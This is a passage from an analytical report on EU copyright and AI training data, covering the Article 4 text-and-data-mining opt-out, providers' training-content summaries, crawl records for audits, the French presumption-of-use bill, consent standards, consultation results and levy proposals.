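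For domains below the threshold, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped and used content from a specific domain. This would answer the hotel's question, but following the recommendation is voluntary. The recommendation also refers to works that rightholders have made available on a domain, so a company could decline to answer the hiking writer's question about the travel forum, where someone else posted the article.

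### The summaries published so far

According to *EU AI Act*, an online dataset that collects providers' summaries, each provider publishes its own and no central register exists. Researchers therefore have to find the summaries before they can assess them.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has done most of this work. With the Mozilla Foundation, it developed a grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) and tried it on five summaries. When enforcement began in August 2026, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38. The lab believed that another 20 models should have had summaries. The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the lab accused most providers of complying superficially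 to avoid their real obligations.

The number of known summaries has since risen to 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which still describes them as vague, incomplete and hard to find. It also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply.

The missing summaries are the clearest failure, because anyone can confirm that a required document is not on a company's website. The grades depend more on the researchers' judgement. The low marks for usefulness may be partly the Commission's fault, because a company could honestly fill in every field of its template and still leave the owners of 90% of the domains it crawled without an answer. Stricter enforcement would produce more complete summaries, but it would not help owners like the hotel.

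### Records that would allow a real check

To check whether a company respected the hotel's refusal, an auditor would need to know what the company's crawler received when it fetched the page, and whether the page then went into the training data. The company can record both.

For each fetch, the crawler could store the address, the time, a fingerprint of the page, any opt-out signal that arrived with it, and a reference to the copy of robots.txt the crawler was relying on. In the case of the rule that changed at noon, that reference would show which version ExampleBot had, which the hotel's log could not. The dataset team would then record whether it kept the page and, if not, which filter removed it.

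Such records are cheap to store. If a crawler fetches 10 billion pages a year and each record takes 300 bytes, a year's records take up 3 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs about $60 a month. Robots.txt files add little. If 40 million hosts each have a 2-kilobyte file, one copy of every file takes up 80 gigabytes, and the crawler only needs to store a file again when it changes.

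A company could falsify its own records, but it can make later changes detectable by depositing a digest of each day's new records with an independent body. If someone later altered a record, the records would no longer match the deposited digest. This does not prove that the records were complete to begin with, so the auditor would also compare a sample of them with the server logs of cooperating websites. A signed GPTBot visit that appears in the hotel's log but not in OpenAI's records would suggest that OpenAI's records are incomplete.

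The auditor would need confidential access to the records and would have to be able to search the training data. The rightholder would get only an answer, for example that the company had copied the article from the hotel's site on 12 August, that no opt-out was in place at the time, and that the article was in the final dataset. The European Parliament suggests a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, which would receive documentation on the use of protected works and compliance with opt-outs, and would notify rightholders when a company used their works. The Parliament also wants companies to keep detailed records of their crawling, although it mentions this mainly when discussing chatbots that fetch pages in real time.

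Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The Commission largely accepts this, and in its template it asks only for very broad size ranges, not the exact mix of sources. The Parliament disagrees, saying that merely naming the third-party content a company used reveals no trade secret under EU law. It wants an itemised list of every protected work.

Both positions seem too sweeping. A complete list of sources, with the amount of text from each, would help a competitor decide which data to buy or collect, but knowing that a company used one article about hiking trails would not. A competitor could still rebuild the list by asking about a million domains one at a time, so the right to ask would have to be limited to a person's own works or website. Article 53 already requires authorities to keep the documentation they receive confidential, and the same rule could apply to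 an auditor.

An itemised list of protected works would also be hard to produce, because nearly every page of original text on the web is protected and a crawler cannot tell who owns it. In practice the list would be billions of web addresses, and the hiking writer would still have to guess which sites had reposted the article. A search by text would serve the writer better than this list.

The main cost would be staff to verify claims, run searches and interpret partial matches. A fixed fee or a limit on the number of requests would keep this cost manageable for large companies. Small developers that train on public datasets could rely on the dataset publisher's records, provided they documented their own filtering.

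### Presuming that a company used a work

No law currently requires such records. Some legislators therefore want courts to assume that a company used a work unless the company proves otherwise.

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption for any generative model on the EU market whose provider has not fully met the transparency duties Parliament envisages. A provider that lost in court would also have to pay the rightholder's reasonable legal costs. In its reply, the Commission promised to check summaries against the template and explore further ways for rightholders to get information, but it did not commit to a presumption.

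A French bill would introduce a presumption of use at national level. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), which the Senate adopted on 8 April, the presumption would apply in civil cases if a single clue from an AI system's development, deployment or output made it plausible that the provider had used a work. A committee of the National Assembly approved the text unchanged, but the full Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

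The bill presumes that a company used a work, but it does not presume that the use was infringing. The Conseil d'Etat explains that if the company invokes the TDM exception, the judge must still decide whether it had lawful access and whether the rightholder had reserved the work in an appropriate manner. If the hiking writer sued and the presumption applied, the court would accept that the company used the article, but the writer would still need a valid reservation. The bill also does not presume when the company made its copy, so the dispute over a refusal posted in September would remain.

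The argument for the presumption is that only the provider knows what it used, and the Conseil d'Etat sees the bill as a way to reduce this imbalance between providers and rightholders. Most available tests of finished models cannot prove that a particular article was in the training data, which supports the argument. Maurel adds that French law already makes similar presumptions, for example that the person named on a published work is its author. He expects companies to document their sources better and to buy licences before anyone sues.

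*Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, objects that the bill would require an impossible proof of a negative, multiply lawsuits and harm French AI companies. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) lists Mistral and the digital industry association AFNUM among the bill's opponents. Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) notes that industry representatives have also warned that some models might leave France, though they named none.

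A company that has kept its training data may be able to show that a particular work was not in it. Software can search the data for long passages of the hiking article, as Fan and colleagues did with newspaper text, and a court can appoint an expert to run the search without disclosing trade secrets. A search that finds nothing is good evidence that the data contained no substantial copy, though it might miss a close paraphrase or a translation.

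The objection is much stronger for companies that have deleted their data, because a company that did so to comply with the storage rule in Article 4(2) would have destroyed its defence. The French bill would also apply to cases already pending when it takes effect, and a defendant cannot go back and create records. For future models, companies could keep fingerprints of the text instead of the text itself, which would take less space and still allow a search for matching passages.

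The bill's low threshold of a single clue is another weakness. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues instead. Maurel considers images in the style of a particular studio a possible clue, but a model can learn a style from fan art and works by imitators. A summary that lists Common Crawl might be another clue if the archive contains the hiking article. However, if the company's filters kept only one page in ten, the article was probably not in the training data. A judge could reject such a clue as too weak, but the bill does not specify how likely it must be that the work was used.

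Two other amendments would have tied the presumption to existing rules. One, *Amendement N°AC8* (Bothorel, 2026), would have limited it to works whose rightholders had already opted out in an appropriate way. This would have fit Article 4's opt-out system, but it would have excluded claims that do not depend on an opt-out, such as claims over pirated copies or memorised lyrics.

*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers that meet the transparency duties in Article 53 from the presumption, but the committee rejected it. With the present template, the exemption would have been far too generous, because a company could have qualified by publishing a summary from which the hotel could learn nothing. The idea is still sound, and the Parliament's proposal has a similar structure. If the exemption depended on keeping crawl records and letting an auditor search the data, honest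 developers would have an affordable way to avoid the presumption, and the hiking writer could get an answer without going to court.

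## Whether a reservation, or its absence, expresses consent

If an auditor confirmed that the hotel's page had no opt-out signal when a company copied the hiking article, this would show at most that the copying was lawful, not that the writer had consented. EU law has a strict standard for consent in data protection and a looser one in copyright, and a writer's silence under Article 4 meets neither.

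### Consent in data protection and copyright

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, not copyright, but its definition of consent is a useful yardstick because it leaves little room for guessing what someone wanted. According to *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or another clear affirmative action. *GDPR Recitals* rules out "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent. A company that processes personal data for several purposes needs consent for all of them.

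Copyright law accepts implied consent, within limits. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Soulier and Doke* (2016), in which two authors challenged a French scheme for out-of-print books published before 2001. The national library listed the books in a public database. If neither the author nor the publisher objected within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions and share the income between them.

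The Court held that copying a work requires its author's prior consent. Authors can consent implicitly, but only if they have actually been informed of the planned use and of the means to prevent it. Otherwise, their consent is "purely hypothetical". The French rules provided for a six-month publicity campaign, with flyers in the national press and banners on news websites. But the Court saw no mechanism for informing authors individually, so it refused to treat their silence as consent.

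The judgment also cites a case in which consent to one use extended to another. An author who had let a newspaper publish articles on a freely accessible website had in essence authorised their communication to all internet users. But an author expects strangers to read articles on an open website. Training a language model is a different use, which few people had in mind when they posted something in 2015. The Advocate General in *Like Company v Google* likewise refused to infer a licence for chatbot answers from free publication.

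Article 4 protects authors less than the French scheme did, because it provides no list of works, no notice and no payment. If silence under Article 4 had to count as consent, it would fail the Court's test.

Article 4 does not have to pass that test, because the Court required consent only for uses that no exception in EU law covers. No exception covered the French scheme, and its cultural purpose could not justify "a derogation not provided for by the EU legislature". The legislature did provide for Article 4, so the exception applies to the hiking article whether the writer approves, is unaware or objects privately. A company that relies on it should therefore not say that the writer consented.

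Another part of the judgment may help people who want to refuse. It requires that authors be able to stop future use of their works without the agreement of people they never authorised to make that use, and without first proving that nobody else holds rights in the works. The hiking writer, who can get a refusal onto the hotel's page only if the hotel cooperates, could cite the judgment to argue that a reservation made elsewhere, such as in a registry, should also count. A company would answer that the Court was protecting an exclusive right which Article 4 has since limited, and that nobody can obey a refusal they cannot find. The second answer seems stronger to the extent that software still cannot match works to registry entries.

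### Silence, a chosen refusal and someone else's setting

Suppose first that the hotel's site has no opt-out signal. Its absence is very weak evidence that the writer consents to training, particularly since most of the artists surveyed in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* had never heard of robots.txt. The absence of a block is better evidence of consent when a newspaper disallows twenty AI crawlers by name and allows one. Someone at the newspaper evidently decided to allow that crawler, and the newspaper may well have a contract with its operator.

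Suppose the writer also has a personal website and deliberately adds a line refusing AI training, knowing roughly what the line is for. This refusal should not have to meet the GDPR's standard for consent, because that standard protects people from giving something away without realising it, and a refusal gives nothing away. The refusal may still cover less than it appears to, if it names only one company's crawler, or the writer may be willing to accept payment and intend it as a starting point for negotiation.

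A rightholder can also use a signal to give permission, for instance by setting a training preference to "yes". This comes closer to consent than anything else a website can publish, because it is an active choice and names a purpose. However, the GDPR lets people withdraw consent, and it is hard to remove an article's influence from a model already trained on it.

A signal is hardest to interpret when someone other than the site's owner has set it. Platform defaults account for most of the listed Czech and Slovak opt-outs. A shop owner who never opened the settings page has expressed no view on AI training, so the default provides almost no evidence of what the owner wants.

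A platform's default opt-out is hard to describe as an express reservation by the rightholder if the owner has never seen the setting. The platform could reply that its contract authorises it to act for its customers, and that a default refusal only restores the usual position in copyright, where companies ask first. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on the contract. Even if a shop's contract gave the platform this authority, it would not cover a product photo that belongs to the manufacturer.

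Someone else's decision can also work against the writer. A "yes" in the hotel's robots.txt would not bind the writer unless their agreement lets the hotel license the hiking article. But if the hotel switches off its hosting company's default refusal, the TDM exception applies again, and the article can be mined as if the writer had given permission.

### People who appear in a work but do not own it

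If the hiking article includes a photograph of a mountain guide, the photographer can reserve the rights in the picture but the guide cannot, because Article 4(3) gives that power only to rightholders. If the photographer permits training, the signal does not show whether anyone asked the guide.

The guide has rights under the GDPR if the photograph identifies them. But consent is only one of the legal grounds on which the GDPR lets companies process personal data. A company may instead claim a legitimate interest, to which the guide may object. This resembles Article 4 more than it resembles consent, since the law allows the use by default and gives the person a way to resist it. The company would have to handle the guide's objection separately from the photographer's reservation, and the usual opt-out formats have no place to record the objection.

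Hutiri and colleagues describe similar gaps for voice actors, whose livelihood depends on a voice that copyright does not protect as such, and for artists whose style others imitate. Some folk songs have no known author, and the communities that cherish them may not regard them as anyone's property. It is unclear whether anyone in such a community could make a reservation on behalf of the rest.

This does not mean that copyright should expand to cover all these interests. Creative Commons considers copyright unsuitable for dealing with deepfakes and prefers personality rights, which protect a person's name and image. That seems right for the guide, who objects to what a system might do with their face and does not dispute the photographer's ownership of the picture. A personality right would also apply to a photograph the guide had not known existed, provided they later found out about the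 use.

### What rightholders tell governments

Nearly all the artists in the survey above wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but the survey did not compare an opt-out with prior permission or payment. Most other figures come from public consultations, where people and organisations choose whether to respond.

The British government consulted on an opt-out exception similar to Article 4 from December 2024 to February 2025. Rendle and colleagues report that the consultation drew more responses than any previous one run by the UK Intellectual Property Office. The government has not settled the matter. Knowledge Rights 21, a group that campaigns for libraries, reports in its questionnaire *KR21 Pulse Survey* (2026) that the government said after two years of consulting that it needed to consult further.

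A record response shows that many people care strongly, but it doesn't show what rightholders in general want. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators has good reason to spend an evening on a government form, while someone who wrote a hiking article years ago and forgot about it has almost none. Yet training datasets contain a great deal of writing by people like the second.

In the United States, the Copyright Office had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright by December 2023. Copyright owners objected that an opt-out would be burdensome, would come too late for models already trained, and would not reach copies on sites they did not control. AI companies answered that an opt-out might be the only workable way to develop AI systems. In May 2025 the Office largely sided with the owners and found opt-outs inconsistent with the principle that using someone's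 work requires consent. The weight of this finding is uncertain because the Office published it only as a draft, the day after the government dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the Office's director.

The most detailed breakdown is of the 432 responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on copyright reform, which closed on 25 June 2026. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) sorted them with a language model and warns that the counts are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact tallies.

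| Position | Responses |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose each work they used | 185 |
| The current opt-out signals do not work | 151 |
| Rightholders should license directly to developers | 125 |
| Keep the opt-out but make it enforceable | 105 |
| Collecting societies should administer licences | 76 |
| Exclude generative AI training from the TDM exception | 72 |
| Any use should require prior consent | 49 |
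| A levy on AI providers | 7 |

A response could support several of these positions. Rightholders and their organisations sent 241 responses, AI and technology companies 33, and individual citizens 23. Most of the citizens wrote about other subjects. The table weights every response equally, so *432 reactions!* (2026) counts the same as a single company's submission, although it comes from Initiative Urheberrecht, a German umbrella group whose member organisations represent more than 140,000 creators and performers.

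The organisations are more divided than their public statements about consent might suggest. Of the 105 responses in favour of keeping and strengthening the opt-out, 95 came from rightholders. The international federations of authors' societies, record companies and film studios all proposed working within the existing system. They may have asked for what they thought they could get, so this doesn't prove that their members prefer an opt-out to being asked first. But citing the consultation as a vote for prior permission is misleading.

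Agreement that the signals are broken is also of limited use. Robots.txt received 34 endorsements, the most of any format, but Open Future notes that rightholders also attacked it more vigorously than any other. CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, called it "an unacceptable format" and opposed a central registry as added bureaucracy. Its members would still need a way to tell crawlers which songs they represent.

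### Keeping the opt-out or asking first

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) argues on economic grounds for keeping the opt-out and standardising it. If every piece of content required a licence, developers would need permission from millions of people, any of whom could refuse or hold out for more money. Economists call the resulting underuse of a resource the tragedy of the anticommons. An opt-out leaves most material available and lets those who object withdraw theirs, provided the rules for a valid reservation are clear.

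If each of the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August crawl had one rightholder, and finding that person and agreeing terms cost an assumed €20 in staff time, the total would be about €800 million before any rightholder received a fee. The real number of rightholders is much higher, because a single forum can have a million authors.

Biga estimates that the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of potential additional output in the EU by 2035, compared with a system of prior permission that substantially slows AI development. An exception without an opt-out would add another €258 billion. Biga assumes the slowdown, so the €942 billion figure is not evidence that prior permission would cause it.

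The €258 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which removing the sites that refused AI crawlers hardly changed the models' scores. Those models were small, and opt-outs could impose other costs, such as legal advice. Still, if the refused pages contribute so little, most of the €258 billion would have to come from something other than the missing data.

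Meta paid for the research behind the brief, which is a reason to examine the assumptions. The conclusion isn't simply Meta's own, though, since in the call for evidence Meta argued for abolishing the opt-out. A more basic objection is to the brief's claim that the opt-out lets rightholders keep control of their work. A publisher with its own server does keep control, but the hiking writer largely doesn't.

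People who want developers to ask first see that writer as typical. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted works, is one of the best-known critics of opt-outs. Hutiri and colleagues draw on his work to argue that nobody can opt out every copy of a work, from every AI system, and keep doing so as the technology changes. A refusal that arrives after training is also too late. On this view, it is unfair to give the task to millions of people who gain nothing from the training when the companies that profit could do it.

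The cost of negotiation is a weaker reply to this than it first appears, because permission can be machine-readable too, so developers don't have to write to every author. Publishing "ai-train=yes" takes no longer than publishing "ai-train=no", and a crawler can process either.

Replacing the opt-out with an opt-in would make works unavailable for training when their authors have published neither a reservation nor a permission. Open Future argues that this would make large parts of the public web unusable for training. Some of these authors would have agreed if asked, and an opt-in would exclude them through inertia, just as the opt-out now includes people who would have refused.

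An opt-in would also make defaults riskier. A hosting company could preselect "yes" for all its customers, perhaps in return for payment from an AI developer. As with entries in a registry, a false permission does more harm than a false refusal. A workable opt-in would therefore need something like the GDPR's rule against pre-ticked boxes and a way to check that the person giving permission owns the work.

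### Permission for particular uses

A single yes or no to training may be the wrong thing to ask for. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony's AI research arm, argue that someone who agrees to training agrees to every later use of the model, forever. A songwriter might welcome a model's use in music lessons but not in political advertisements that imitate their style. A signal given at training time can't allow one use and rule out the other, because the same model can be used for both.

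They also propose a check at inference, when a finished model responds to a user. The songwriter would record conditions in advance. When a user asked for a campaign song in the songwriter's style, software would compare the request with the conditions and block it. Uses would remain forbidden unless the rightholder had opted in.

Outsiders can test this without access to the training data, which is not true of most controls on training. The songwriter can send the forbidden request to the service and check the response. A researcher could send a thousand such requests and publish the failure rate.

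The check works best when a request names a person or a work. If someone asks for a two-day walk with mountain views, the answer may draw slightly on the hiking article and on ten thousand other pages. Hutiri and colleagues themselves note that tracing an output to particular training examples is difficult. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer could also remove the check. It could supplement a decision about training, which the paper still treats as important, but it would do little for authors who don't want their work in a model at all.

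### Payment instead of refusal

*The TDM Opt-Out in the EU*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, proposes legally requiring developers to pay instead of relying on individual refusals. It mainly argues that a refusal benefits neither side unless it leads to a licence, since the developer loses the text and the author earns nothing. Licences mostly go to owners of large collections, because negotiating with each small owner costs too much. The post adds that models trained mainly on licensed mainstream works could neglect smaller languages and cultures. Refusals also require rightholders to give technology companies detailed data about their works, which could make them more dependent on those companies.

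Its last argument is less convincing. The claim is that if other countries copied the EU's rules, developers might have to train a separate model for each territory, which would use a lot of energy. A developer could avoid this by training one model that excludes works opted out in any territory.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) describes a system in which companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into a fund, wherever they had trained the models. Collecting societies would distribute most of the money to rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, open knowledge projects and similar institutions would receive a fixed share. In return, reservations under Article 4 would no longer apply to training on publicly available content.

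Such a system would be much easier to check, because an auditor would examine a company's sales instead of trying to establish whether one article was among trillions of tokens. The date on which the hotel changed its robots.txt would no longer matter. However, the writer could not refuse. Rightholders would keep control by restricting access, for example with a paywall, but the writer cannot put a paywall on the hotel's website.

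The payments might also be small. Suppose companies earned €20 billion a year from such models in the EU and paid 2% of it into the fund, which gave two thirds to 10 million rightholders. Each would receive about €27 a year on average. The hiking writer would first have to register with a collecting society, and many rightholders would not register. The French scheme for out-of-print books had the same problem, and its law assigned untraceable authors' money to literary and library projects.

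Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a letter from an international alliance of creative-industry groups to Australia's prime minister, opposes similar plans there. It argues that creators would receive a tiny fraction of their works' value and that compulsory licences would end the market for voluntary ones. The second argument is persuasive for companies that already sell licences but weak for the hiking writer, whom no AI developer is likely to approach.

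Initiative Urheberrecht wants payment for both training and outputs, while keeping the individual opt-out. This would answer the objection that money cannot replace a refusal. It would also bring back the problem of finding and proving each refusal, but less would be at stake because authors who failed to opt out would still receive some payment.

### Research and open knowledge

Strict permission rules could also affect people who are not building commercial chatbots. In *Silence Has a Cost*, written for Knowledge Rights 21, Wyber (2026) warns that copyright rules aimed at large American companies would apply equally to small, public and open models. Universities would then pay again to analyse publicly funded research, having already paid for the research itself, subscriptions and licences to share copies internally. Creative Commons adds that developers of public-interest AI already struggle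 to tell whether a work is under copyright and which opt-outs apply.

A legislator could avoid much of this harm by requiring prior permission only for commercial training and leaving the research exception in Article 3 alone. But data copied for research can also be used commercially. Initiative Urheberrecht points to *Kneschke v LAION*, where a dataset made for research could also serve commercial developers. Creative Commons wants to widen the research exception to allow partnerships between public bodies and companies, which would help real research projects but also create more ways for research data to reach commercial developers. A rule that covered the later commercial copy, whatever the legal basis of the first one, would protect authors better than restricting researchers.

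### Disagreements about facts and about burdens

Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. Others are about who should do the work, or bear the loss, when nobody knows what an author wants.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people who write on the web agree to training if asked? | Factual | A survey of authors drawn at random from a training dataset |
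| How much worse are models without unlicensed text? | Factual | Matched training runs at full commercial size |
| Does licensing reach small rightholders? | Factual | Records of who has received money from existing deals |
| Who has to act if an author has expressed no preference? | Burden | A political decision |
| Who bears the loss if a refusal is missing, wrong or out of date? | Burden | A political decision |
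| May the law replace a right to refuse with a payment? | Values | A political decision |

The survey of authors would be especially useful because the consultations missed the people whose work Article 4 makes available for training when they don't opt out. Even a clear result would not settle the matter alone. If 70% of authors were happy for companies to train on their work, an opt-out would match most authors' wishes, but the other 30% would still have to find out about it and act. Someone who regards consent as an individual right would not accept that the majority can consent for them.

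### The Commission's 2026 consultation

The European Commission has reopened the question but has not yet chosen an answer. On 29 September 2026 it launched a targeted consultation on the use of protected content in AI, online piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. The Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* invites rightholders, AI providers, collecting societies, research organisations, consumer groups and others to respond by 3 November, but by late October Wyber was giving the deadline as 10 November.

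The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has separate pages on licensing and enforcement in generative AI and on AI-generated imitations of performers. The second topic would cover a singer but apparently not the mountain guide in the photograph. According to Wyber, the options include new rights to payment, audits, and ways of identifying crawlers' traffic. Wyber expects open-access repositories to welcome the last of these, but argues that demanding to know who is behind the crawlers would go against wider principles.

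In its earlier call for evidence, the Commission said it wanted to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI providers to obtain protected content. Requiring prior permission would help creators' pay but make content harder to obtain, and the present exception does roughly the reverse. A levy could serve both aims, which probably explains why it receives serious attention though only seven of the 432 responses supported it.

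Initiative Urheberrecht expects a legislative initiative in the first quarter of 2027. Biga points out that the Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate any change, and each member state would have to put it into national law. Companies will therefore probably train several more generations of models under the present Article 4.
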